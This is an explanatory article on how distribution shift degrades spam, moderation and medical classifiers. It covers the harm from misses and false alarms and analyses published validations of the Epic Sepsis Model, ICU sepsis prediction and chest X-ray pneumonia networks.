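# Out-of-distribution failures in spam, toxicity and healthcare classifiers: the harm they cause and how the risk is assessed

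## Distribution shift, classification errors and the harm they cause

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to a category. Hospitals run classifiers on patient records to find people who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and on scans to find tumours. Online platforms use them to find abusive comments, and mail providers use them to filter out spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Developers fit a classifier to labelled examples, called training data, and usually test it on other examples from the same collection. Hospitals, platforms and mail providers then use it on patients, speakers and messages from outside that collection.

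A distribution shift is any difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. New data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Data from a different distribution, such as another hospital, year or group of speakers, are out-of-distribution (OOD). A test on held-back examples measures only ID error. In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) warn that collecting more data from the same source does not fix distribution shift, and that even an independent dataset can share the original's gaps. For example, if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, most studies will have too few of them. External validation, which means testing a finished model on labelled data from a site or period not used to build it, is therefore useful but does not guarantee that the model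 will work on other OOD data.

### From score to decision

In classification, a model usually computes a score s(x) for each input x, and software flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold t. In medicine, the score is often an estimated probability, and a flag leads to a blood test, a referral or another follow-up.

A false positive, or false alarm, is a negative case that the classifier flags. A false negative, or miss, is a positive case that it does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves alone. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so neither figure means much without the other. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are positive. It depends on prevalence, the share of positive cases in the population. The rarer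 a disease is, the larger the share of flags that fall on healthy people, and the lower the PPV.

Two further measures, AUROC and calibration, evaluate the score itself. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk should turn out to be ill. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100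 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the probabilities would then be too low to justify advanced surgery even for women at extreme risk. Conversely, a forecast that gives everybody the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that it is useless for guiding decisions.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A patient with probability r of being ill should be flagged when r × (harm of a miss) is greater than (1 − r) × (harm of a false alarm), so the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from different countries have proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. The rule only works if the score is calibrated.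 If a shift means that patients with a score of 10% now have a true risk of 4%, surgeons who keep the 10% threshold are accepting up to 24 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, instead of the nine they intended.

### Kinds of shift

Here p is the distribution of the training data, q is the distribution of the data in use, x is an input and y is its correct label. A distribution shift means that p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). The joint distribution can be factored as p(x) × p(y | x) or as p(y) × p(x | y). *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out the usual taxonomy, which groups shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same.

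Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between training and deployment, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same: p(x) ≠ q(x), while p(y | x) = q(y | x). This happens when a hospital leaves noisy scans out of its training set but then runs the classifier on every scan, because any given image still carries the same probability of disease. It also happens when a platform trains a filter on long comments under news articles and then uses it on short messages in a gaming forum, or when a company opens an office abroad and begins to receive invoices in a second language. Both of these text examples count as covariate shift only if people would still judge the same text in the same way. A flexible model that has learned p(y | x) well can still work, but a model too simple for its data is more likely to fail. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a straight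 line fitted to a curve, which fits reasonably well where the training data are and badly elsewhere.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes (p(y) ≠ q(y)), but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same (p(x | y) = q(x | y)). For example, a disease may become rarer but look the same in those who have it. A harassment campaign may multiply the share of abusive comments without changing their wording, and a wave of spam from familiar templates may double the share of spam in the mail. Developers also create label shift on purpose when they balance a training set so that half its cases are positive. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same under label shift because each depends only on how inputs look within one class, but PPV and calibration change.

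Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the scores with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the odds of each score by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. Flores and colleagues base their method of comparing clinical models on this correction. For example, a score of 0.80 from a model trained on balanced data has odds of 4 to 1. On a ward with a prevalence of 7%, the prevalence odds are 0.07/0.93, so the corrected odds are about 0.30 and the patient's probability of being ill is 23%.

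Concept shift, called concept drift when it happens over time, is a change in the relation between inputs and the correct label, so that p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x). Label shift also changes p(y | x), but only by changing how common each class is. Under concept shift, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines it, the distribution of inputs within each class changes too. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before vaccination to predict death among COVID-19 patients. It would badly overestimate the risk once the vaccine had spread, because patients of the same age with the same scan would be more likely to survive. In moderation, a community may adopt an old insult as a friendly name for itself, or a platform may rewrite its rules on what counts as abuse. In email, fraudsters may begin to copy genuine delivery notices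 word for word, so that a text that used to be harmless is now probably phishing. No method can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind, because the old data contain no sign of them.

A classifier can also get worse when the mix of groups changes but nothing changes within any group, which is called subpopulation shift. If a classifier errs on 5% of cases in one group and 25% in another, and the second group makes up a tenth of the training data, the overall error is 7%. If the same classifier is used where the groups are equal in size, the error is 15%. Such shifts happen when a hospital opens a clinic in a different district, when a platform gains speakers of a dialect, or when a mail provider signs up small businesses as well as private users. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) observes that models often do poorly on groups with few training examples, so growth in these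 groups would raise the overall error. For this reason, researchers report worst-group performance, which is the classifier's performance on the subgroup where it does worst. They first have to know which groups to check, and *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) notes that badly served groups are hard to define in advance because disadvantages overlap.

Real shifts are seldom purely of one type. A hospital with older patients will see both different measurements and more disease. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses such mixtures as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. The type matters because the Bayes correction that repairs scores under label shift would spoil correct scores under covariate shift. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), the two cannot be told apart from data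 alone under the paper's assumptions, so choosing a correction requires knowing or assuming how the change came about.

A distribution shift does not always raise a classifier's error. In theory it can do unlimited damage, but Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that in practice distributions change constantly, often with negligible effect. A systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found that 81% lost accuracy on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC, while about one in five showed no decline. Detecting a shift is therefore a reason to measure error again, but it does not by itself show that error has risen.

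### From errors to harm

Errors matter through their consequences, and a simple formula connects the two:

expected harm per case = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm

The miss rate (1 − sensitivity) and the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) are the error rates in the two-class form of the expected cost in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022). *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends taking these rates from the evaluation data and the prevalence from the setting where the classifier will be used. This is valid under label shift, but under other shifts the error rates may change too.

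In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients with a disease prevalence of 7%, 700 are ill. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 finds 420 of them and misses 280, and it raises 930 false alarms among the 9,300 who are well. We assume that each miss causes 50 units of harm and each false alarm causes 1.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Misses | False alarms | PPV | Total harm |
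|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.60 | 280 | 930 | 31% | 14,930 |
| 2% | 0.60 | 80 | 980 | 11% | 4,980 |
| 7% | 0.40 | 420 | 930 | 23% | 21,930 |

The fall in prevalence from 7% to 2% is a pure label shift. Total harm drops because fewer people are ill, but the alarm becomes more tiresome to use because about nine in ten flags are now false, up from seven in ten. The shift in the last row is the dangerous one, because sensitivity falls to 0.40, misses rise by half and harm rises by 47%, while overall accuracy slips only from 87.9% to 86.5%. The ward also gets 1,210 flags instead of 1,350, so staff could easily think that fewer patients are ill.

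The fixed costs are a simplification. With these numbers, flagging every patient at 7% prevalence would cost 9,300 units, less than using the classifier, because a cost ratio of 50 to 1 puts the right threshold at about 2%. On a real ward, flagging everyone would be useless, since each false alarm makes staff less likely to respond to the next.

Harm also depends on what people do with the output. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems that were used in different ways in routine work at a large healthcare organisation. One listed patients at risk of deterioration for the ward team to review, a sepsis model sent alerts in real time, and a diagnostic model showed its result during the consultation without interrupting. A missed case does much more damage when staff visit only flagged patients than when a nurse examines the patient anyway.

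### Who bears the errors

When a medical classifier misses a case, the patient may be treated late or not at all. A false alarm can also harm the patient, as in the ADNEX case, where it means advanced surgery for a benign tumour. False bedside alerts burden the staff first, and then the patients they would otherwise have been seeing.

In content moderation, false positives and false negatives harm different people. A false positive silences the author of a harmless comment, and where these errors cluster on comments that merely name a religion or an ethnic group, they silence members of that group in particular. A false negative harms the people whom the comment attacks. A platform that moves its classification threshold therefore reduces one kind of harm but increases the other, and a single accuracy figure does not show this trade-off.

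For ordinary spam, unlike in medicine, a false positive does more harm than a miss. A miss wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, whereas a false positive may hide a job offer or a court notice, harming both sender and recipient. Suppose a lost message does 50 units of harm and a delivered spam message does 1, and that half of 10,000 messages are spam. A filter that misses 5% of the spam and blocks 0.1% of the legitimate mail lets through 250 spam messages and loses 5 genuine ones, for a total harm of 500. If a shift raises the share of legitimate mail blocked to 0.5%, the filter loses 25 genuine messages and the total harm triples to 1,500. These weights don't suit phishing, because one missed message can let thieves empty an account or enter an employer's network.

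Some errors are also harder for the people they harm to notice. A doctor recognises a false alarm at the bedside but may not discover a missed patient until days later. Email users notice spam in their inbox at once, but they don't see the legitimate messages that the filter blocked. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about the visible errors, which in medicine and email tend to be the less harmful ones.

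### Why these failures count as safety problems

Conventional software often stops or prints a warning when it receives the wrong type of input. Rabanser and colleagues write that machine-learning systems, by contrast, "tend to fail silently". A classifier returns a score for any input it receives. Counting the errors requires correct labels, which are plentiful during training but scarce or absent in use, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied, sepsis outcomes took 3 to 14 days to reach the record, and confirmed outpatient diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks.

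The same study shows that a model can keep ranking patients well while its probability estimates become less accurate. Over the first six months of use, the sepsis model's AUROC, the usual summary measure of ranking, barely moved, from 0.80 to 0.79, but its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 (the ideal is 1, and a lower value means that high risk estimates are too high and low ones too low). Later the AUROC fell to 0.75 and the slope to 0.69. Nobody had changed the model or its threshold. The decline was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics, but the data are retrospective and come from four anonymised systems at one organisation, so they do not establish the cause. *TRIAGE* warns that stable overall figures can also hide drift in a vulnerable subgroup.

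A classifier's confidence score offers limited protection against errors on unfamiliar cases. Many classifiers spread a total probability of 1 over the categories they were built with, so they assign a disease absent from training to one of those categories, sometimes with a high score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes how a medical system could be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that it never passes the case to a person. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the balanced accuracy (average accuracy over the diagnoses) of the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-imaging competition fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard.

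The effect of distribution shift on confidence depends on the model. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer image networks on altered versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. In general, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older networks were already overconfident and became more so. The newer ones started out underconfident, and on a freshly collected test set the gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank by 0.022 to 0.037. Standard recalibration methods helped on familiar data, but under severe image corruption they left one of the newer networks worse calibrated than it was with no correction. The ranking of networks on web photographs also carried over poorly to four sets of biomedical images. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a recent model will report low confidence when it is wrong.

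People also adjust to the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and its effect is strongest when the tool misses a case, because no alarm prompts anyone to look. Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to dismiss true alarms after enough false ones. Both also affect the data, since the treatment a patient gets after an alert changes the outcome that is later used as the label.

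These failures do more harm when many hospitals use the same model. One doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, and a colleague with different training may catch it. Hospitals that install the same model share its blind spots, so checking its output against another hospital's copy doesn't provide an independent second opinion. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary alert that hospitals widely adopted before external evaluations reported that it ranked patients poorly and misjudged their risk.

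## Sepsis alerts that perform differently from hospital to hospital

Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression. It multiplied each input from the patient's record by a fixed weight and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100. A penalty during training kept the weights small. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed the hospital's threshold. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that many health systems install such tools without first testing them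 on their own patients.

### The Michigan validation of version 1

To validate a sepsis model externally, researchers use the records of consecutive patients to determine who had sepsis and when it began. They discard every score from after onset, because it can't predict sepsis that has already begun, and compare the remaining scores with what happened to the patients.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. It missed about two-thirds of the septic patients and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

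Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was defined. A member of the Michigan team, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

A sepsis model's measured performance can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model silently (without showing staff its output) on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the usual research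 definition, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that compares its own result with a developer's claim therefore has to check that both used the same definition, or it may mistake a difference in labelling for a distribution shift.

### Scores that follow clinicians' suspicion

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis two hours later, a retrospective analysis counts the higher score as a two-hour warning, although the doctor had already acted. The input therefore improves the model's validation results but gives doctors little help. Antibiotic orders can also act as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. An order is weaker evidence of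 sepsis in hospitals where doctors prescribe antibiotics at the slightest suspicion than in hospitals where they wait for test results.

Researchers can check for this by discarding every score produced after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. Wong and colleagues did so in their 2026 study of version 2, taking as that sign the earliest order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 across sites to 0.80–0.90. Version 1's AUROC fell more in the same comparison. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in version 2's AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of version 2's accuracy there probably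 came from patients staff were already worried about.

The labels also depend on clinicians, because the 2026 study counted a patient as septic only if somebody had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would not count as a miss, so the reported sensitivity could be too high at a hospital where staff overlook many cases.

### The alerts that Michigan switched off in April 2020

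In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the version 1 alerts because nurses reported too many. The episode has become a standard example of distribution shift. In the usual account, the pandemic changed the patient mix, so a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant COVID-19. That change in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis would be a concept shift, and it would make the model's weights wrong.

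Some retellings confuse this episode with the 2021 validation. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* presents the change in the meaning of fever as an explanation for the missed cases in that study. This cannot be right, because the model missed those cases at Michigan before the pandemic. The patients were in hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

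Whether the model's accuracy fell further in April 2020 is less clear. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a study of four health systems in which alerts rose after the pandemic began, even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients. Total alerts rose by 43%. The researchers, quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, wrote that the cancelled operations and the sicker patients who remained could explain why a larger share of patients set off alerts. When fairly healthy surgical patients stay at home, even a model that works exactly as before will flag a larger share of the patients who remain in hospital.

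Alert counts do not show which explanation is right, because they do not include how many alerts were correct. Michigan may have had good reason to pause the alerts either way, since a 43% rise in interruptions burdens an overstretched hospital even if the alerts are as accurate as before.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still using version 1.

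Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) in four US health systems, starting when each system switched from version 1. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large referral hospital. Emory, in Georgia, contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed one safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. All four systems had fine-tuned the model on local data. Sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, occurred in 7,401 encounters (3.3%). For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of septic patients before onset and measured its other error rates at that threshold.

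| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis incidence before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Septic encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis incidence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
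| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was 7% to 14%, or roughly 6 to 13 false alarms for each true one.

The exclusions make version 2 look more sensitive than it is in use. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of septic encounters, depending on how quickly each hospital drew and processed blood. If we count them as patients who got no usable warning, the model flagged about 42% of Michigan's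 septic patients in time and about 54% of Emory's. Many of the excluded patients may have been visibly ill on arrival, in which case an alert would have added little. Still, a hospital with a slow laboratory should expect lower sensitivity than the 60% figure suggests.

The four systems were also using version 2's alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of a sepsis case, so some of the model's correct predictions could have resulted from its own alerts. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, which suggests this effect was small.

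### What happens when a hospital copies a threshold

At the thresholds in the table, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the other three systems. A version 2 score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Fine-tuning also gives each system a slightly different model with its own scale, so a hospital that copies its neighbour's threshold is using one set for a different model.

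Suppose a hospital like Michigan has 10,000 encounters, 400 of them septic. At a threshold of 14, the model flags 240 septic patients and misses 160. If the hospital copies Emory's threshold of 37, and we assume only 120 of the septic patients reach it, misses rise to 280. The model also sends fewer alerts, and a larger share of them will probably be correct, so the nurses may well think the system has improved. The harm is more visible when a hospital copies a lower threshold. If MetroHealth used Michigan's threshold of 14 instead of its own 35, it would catch more septic patients, but its staff would have to deal with many more false alarms.

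A vendor's default threshold has the same problem. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for the initial evaluation of version 2. This would catch fewer than 60% of septic patients at Michigan, and more than 60% at Emory and MetroHealth but with more false alarms. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found the best balance between sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 9, which caught 82% of septic patients with a PPV of 11%.

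Alternatively, the hospital can run the model on its own recent patients whose outcomes are known, decide what sensitivity it needs or how many alerts its staff can handle, and use the results to choose a threshold that meets that target. It has to repeat this whenever it retrains the model.

### Does distribution shift explain the spread?

The data only partly support the conclusion that the range from 0.82 to 0.92 shows how much distribution shift degrades a model when it moves between hospitals.

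PPV depends on incidence as well as error rates, so hospitals with similar PPVs can have different error rates. The model flags 12% of non-septic patients at OHSU and only 6% at Emory, but the two have almost the same PPV because sepsis is nearly twice as common among OHSU's patients. If MetroHealth kept its error rates but had Michigan's incidence, its PPV would be about 39% instead of 20%. With Michigan's error rates and its own incidence, its PPV would be about 6%. However, a pure label shift cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would leave specificity at a given sensitivity unchanged, and specificity ranged from 0.83 to 0.96.

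Case mix is a more plausible explanation. AUROC depends on how closely the patients without sepsis resemble those with it, though not directly on how common sepsis is. A septic patient is harder to tell from a transplant patient with several failing organs than from a young adult with a sprained ankle. Michigan and OHSU, the two referral centres, had sicker patients and longer stays, and more of their sepsis began after admission, when it is harder to predict.

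Case mix alone can change a model's AUROC substantially. At Mass General Brigham, the model's AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 for those admitted from it. Across triage levels, it ranged from 0.95 for less urgent patients to 0.74 for those needing immediate care, a wider range than the one across the four health systems. Two hospitals with different case mixes could therefore get very different AUROCs from the same model, even if patients with the same record had the same risk of sepsis at both.

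Fine-tuning is another reason for caution, because each system had already adapted version 2 to its own past patients. The study therefore mostly tested the model on later patients in the system it had been tuned for, which is not a pure OOD test. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model would have performed without tuning.

Version 1 comes closer to such a test because its weights were the same everywhere. Its AUROC varied by 0.19 across the four systems, compared with 0.10 for version 2. Tuning may have narrowed the range by removing some of the effect of shift, but version 2 also has a different algorithm and different inputs, which could explain the difference too.

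The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local tuning, running it silently over 31,951 hospitalisations in three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four tuned systems. By this measure, moving the untuned model to a new health system did not obviously hurt its performance, although one region is limited evidence and the study defined sepsis slightly differently. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and PPV 14.5%, but performance varied widely by age. The model caught only 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34. Among those over 69 it caught 67%, but it also wrongly flagged almost a third of the patients without sepsis.

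### Alert burden

The PPV of 13% to 26% is calculated per encounter, regardless of how many scores each encounter produced. A typical patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Nurses and doctors see alerts one at a time, so whether sepsis is likely to follow soon after an alert matters more to them than the per-encounter figure.

Wong and colleagues therefore also evaluated individual scores, at the same thresholds. They asked how many alerts staff would have to assess to find one patient who became septic within a set period:

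- 24 to 69 alerts for sepsis within four hours;
- 21 to 35 alerts for sepsis within 12 hours;
- 4 to 8 alerts for sepsis at any later point in the stay.

The long prediction horizon suits a watchlist that a team reviews once a day, but it is less useful for deciding whether to start treatment in the next few hours.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by encounter also overstates how well a model ranks patients by risk. In their data, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours and septic patients 6.8 days, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm. When the researchers evaluated the scores hour by hour instead, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The tuned versions in the four-system study did much better on individual scores, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Tuning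 probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, which is probably a harder test than pooling all the scores.

Hospitals often respond to excess alerts by silencing repeats for some hours. In the four-system study, an eight-hour silence would have cut alerts substantially, but the remaining alerts would have been no more accurate. At Tufts, simulated silencing lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. The researchers suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and that the silencing it triggers hides later alerts that would have been useful.

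### Change over time in intensive care

A model can also encounter unfamiliar data at the hospital where it was built, because treatments, record-keeping and patients change over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, measured this effect with intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients up to 2019. Four hours after a patient was admitted to intensive care, the networks predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis within seven days. AUROC fell most for sepsis, dropping by 0.090 for patients from 2017–2019.

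The researchers applied the average error rates to 100 hypothetical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, using an alert that triggers at a predicted risk of 10%.

| Training data | Test data | Misses among 11 septic patients | False alarms among 89 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

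For every 100 such patients, doctors who relied on the original test results would expect about 4 missed cases and 25 false alarms, but would get about 5 and 32. The change would be hard to notice on a single ward, but over 10,000 patients it would mean roughly 90 more missed cases and 700 more false alarms. Sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and specificity from 0.72 to 0.64, so raising or lowering the threshold could not have repaired both. The relation between the records and sepsis had changed, although the study did not investigate why.

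Retraining on data up to 2016 recovered part of the loss. The researchers also tried several methods designed to learn patterns that stay stable over time, some of which used unlabelled records from the new period, but none was clearly better than ordinary retraining. The hospital's anonymised records give dates only in three-year blocks, so the researchers could not determine how quickly a model's performance declines. Dutta and colleagues followed version 2 for less than six months and detected no decline.

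### Other sepsis models at new hospitals

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The confidence interval shows how precisely the average is known, but a hospital choosing a model needs the prediction interval, which estimates the range for a comparable model in a new setting. That range was 0.660 to 0.983. At the bottom of it, a model would do little better than version 1 of Epic's model did on Michigan's patients from 2018 and 2019. Most of the studies were retrospective and many reused the same public datasets, but keeping only one study for each of these datasets barely narrowed the range.

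The low end is realistic for a model used in another country without local tuning. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, trained the same type of neural network separately on intensive-care records from Boston and from Amsterdam. On Amsterdam patients, the locally trained network had an AUROC of 0.89 and the one from Boston 0.77. On Boston patients, the network from Amsterdam reached only 0.60, compared with the 0.83 that the method's developers had reported for local training. It caught 47% of the Boston patients who went into septic shock, and only after its threshold was lowered from 0.0125, the best value in Amsterdam, to 0.0015, the best value in Boston.

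Much of the difference between the two hospitals came from how they kept records. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was missing for 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. Laboratory values that had helped a network at its own hospital lost their predictive value at the other one, or even pushed predictions in the wrong direction, while vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate kept more of their predictive value. A network trained on data from both hospitals had AUROCs of 0.75 in Boston and 0.84 in Amsterdam, better than a network transferred from the other hospital but worse than one trained locally.

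Results can also vary widely within one country. Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained sepsis models on patients from an emergency department in Palermo. They tested the models on five other Italian patient groups, which they chose because the groups differed from the Palermo patients in known ways. Some were in intensive care, one included only patients with suspected sepsis, and one came from a hospital whose blood analyser did not provide a measurement that the main models used. The AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98 on Palermo patients held back from training and 0.75 to 0.95 on the other groups.

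## Chest X-ray and tumour classifiers at unfamiliar hospitals

Medical images, like the records that sepsis models use, carry traces of the hospital that produced them. X-ray technicians place markers beside the patient, manufacturers process images in different ways, and laboratories stain tissue with different amounts of dye. An image classifier can learn to recognise a hospital from these traces and then use the hospital to predict the disease.

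### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays still work at other hospitals. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for X-ray networks. They used 158,323 images: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient-care network. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on patients whose images they had kept out of training. Indiana was an external test for all three networks, since none was trained on its images. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

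| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital networks did worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their results at Indiana did not differ significantly from their internal results, but only 39 Indiana images had a pneumonia label, so a sizeable drop could easily have gone undetected. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network at Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

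The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test images, by far the best internal result. But on each hospital's images alone, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital. Its advantage on the combined set came from distinguishing the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that a classifier that ranks images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have an AUROC of 0.861.

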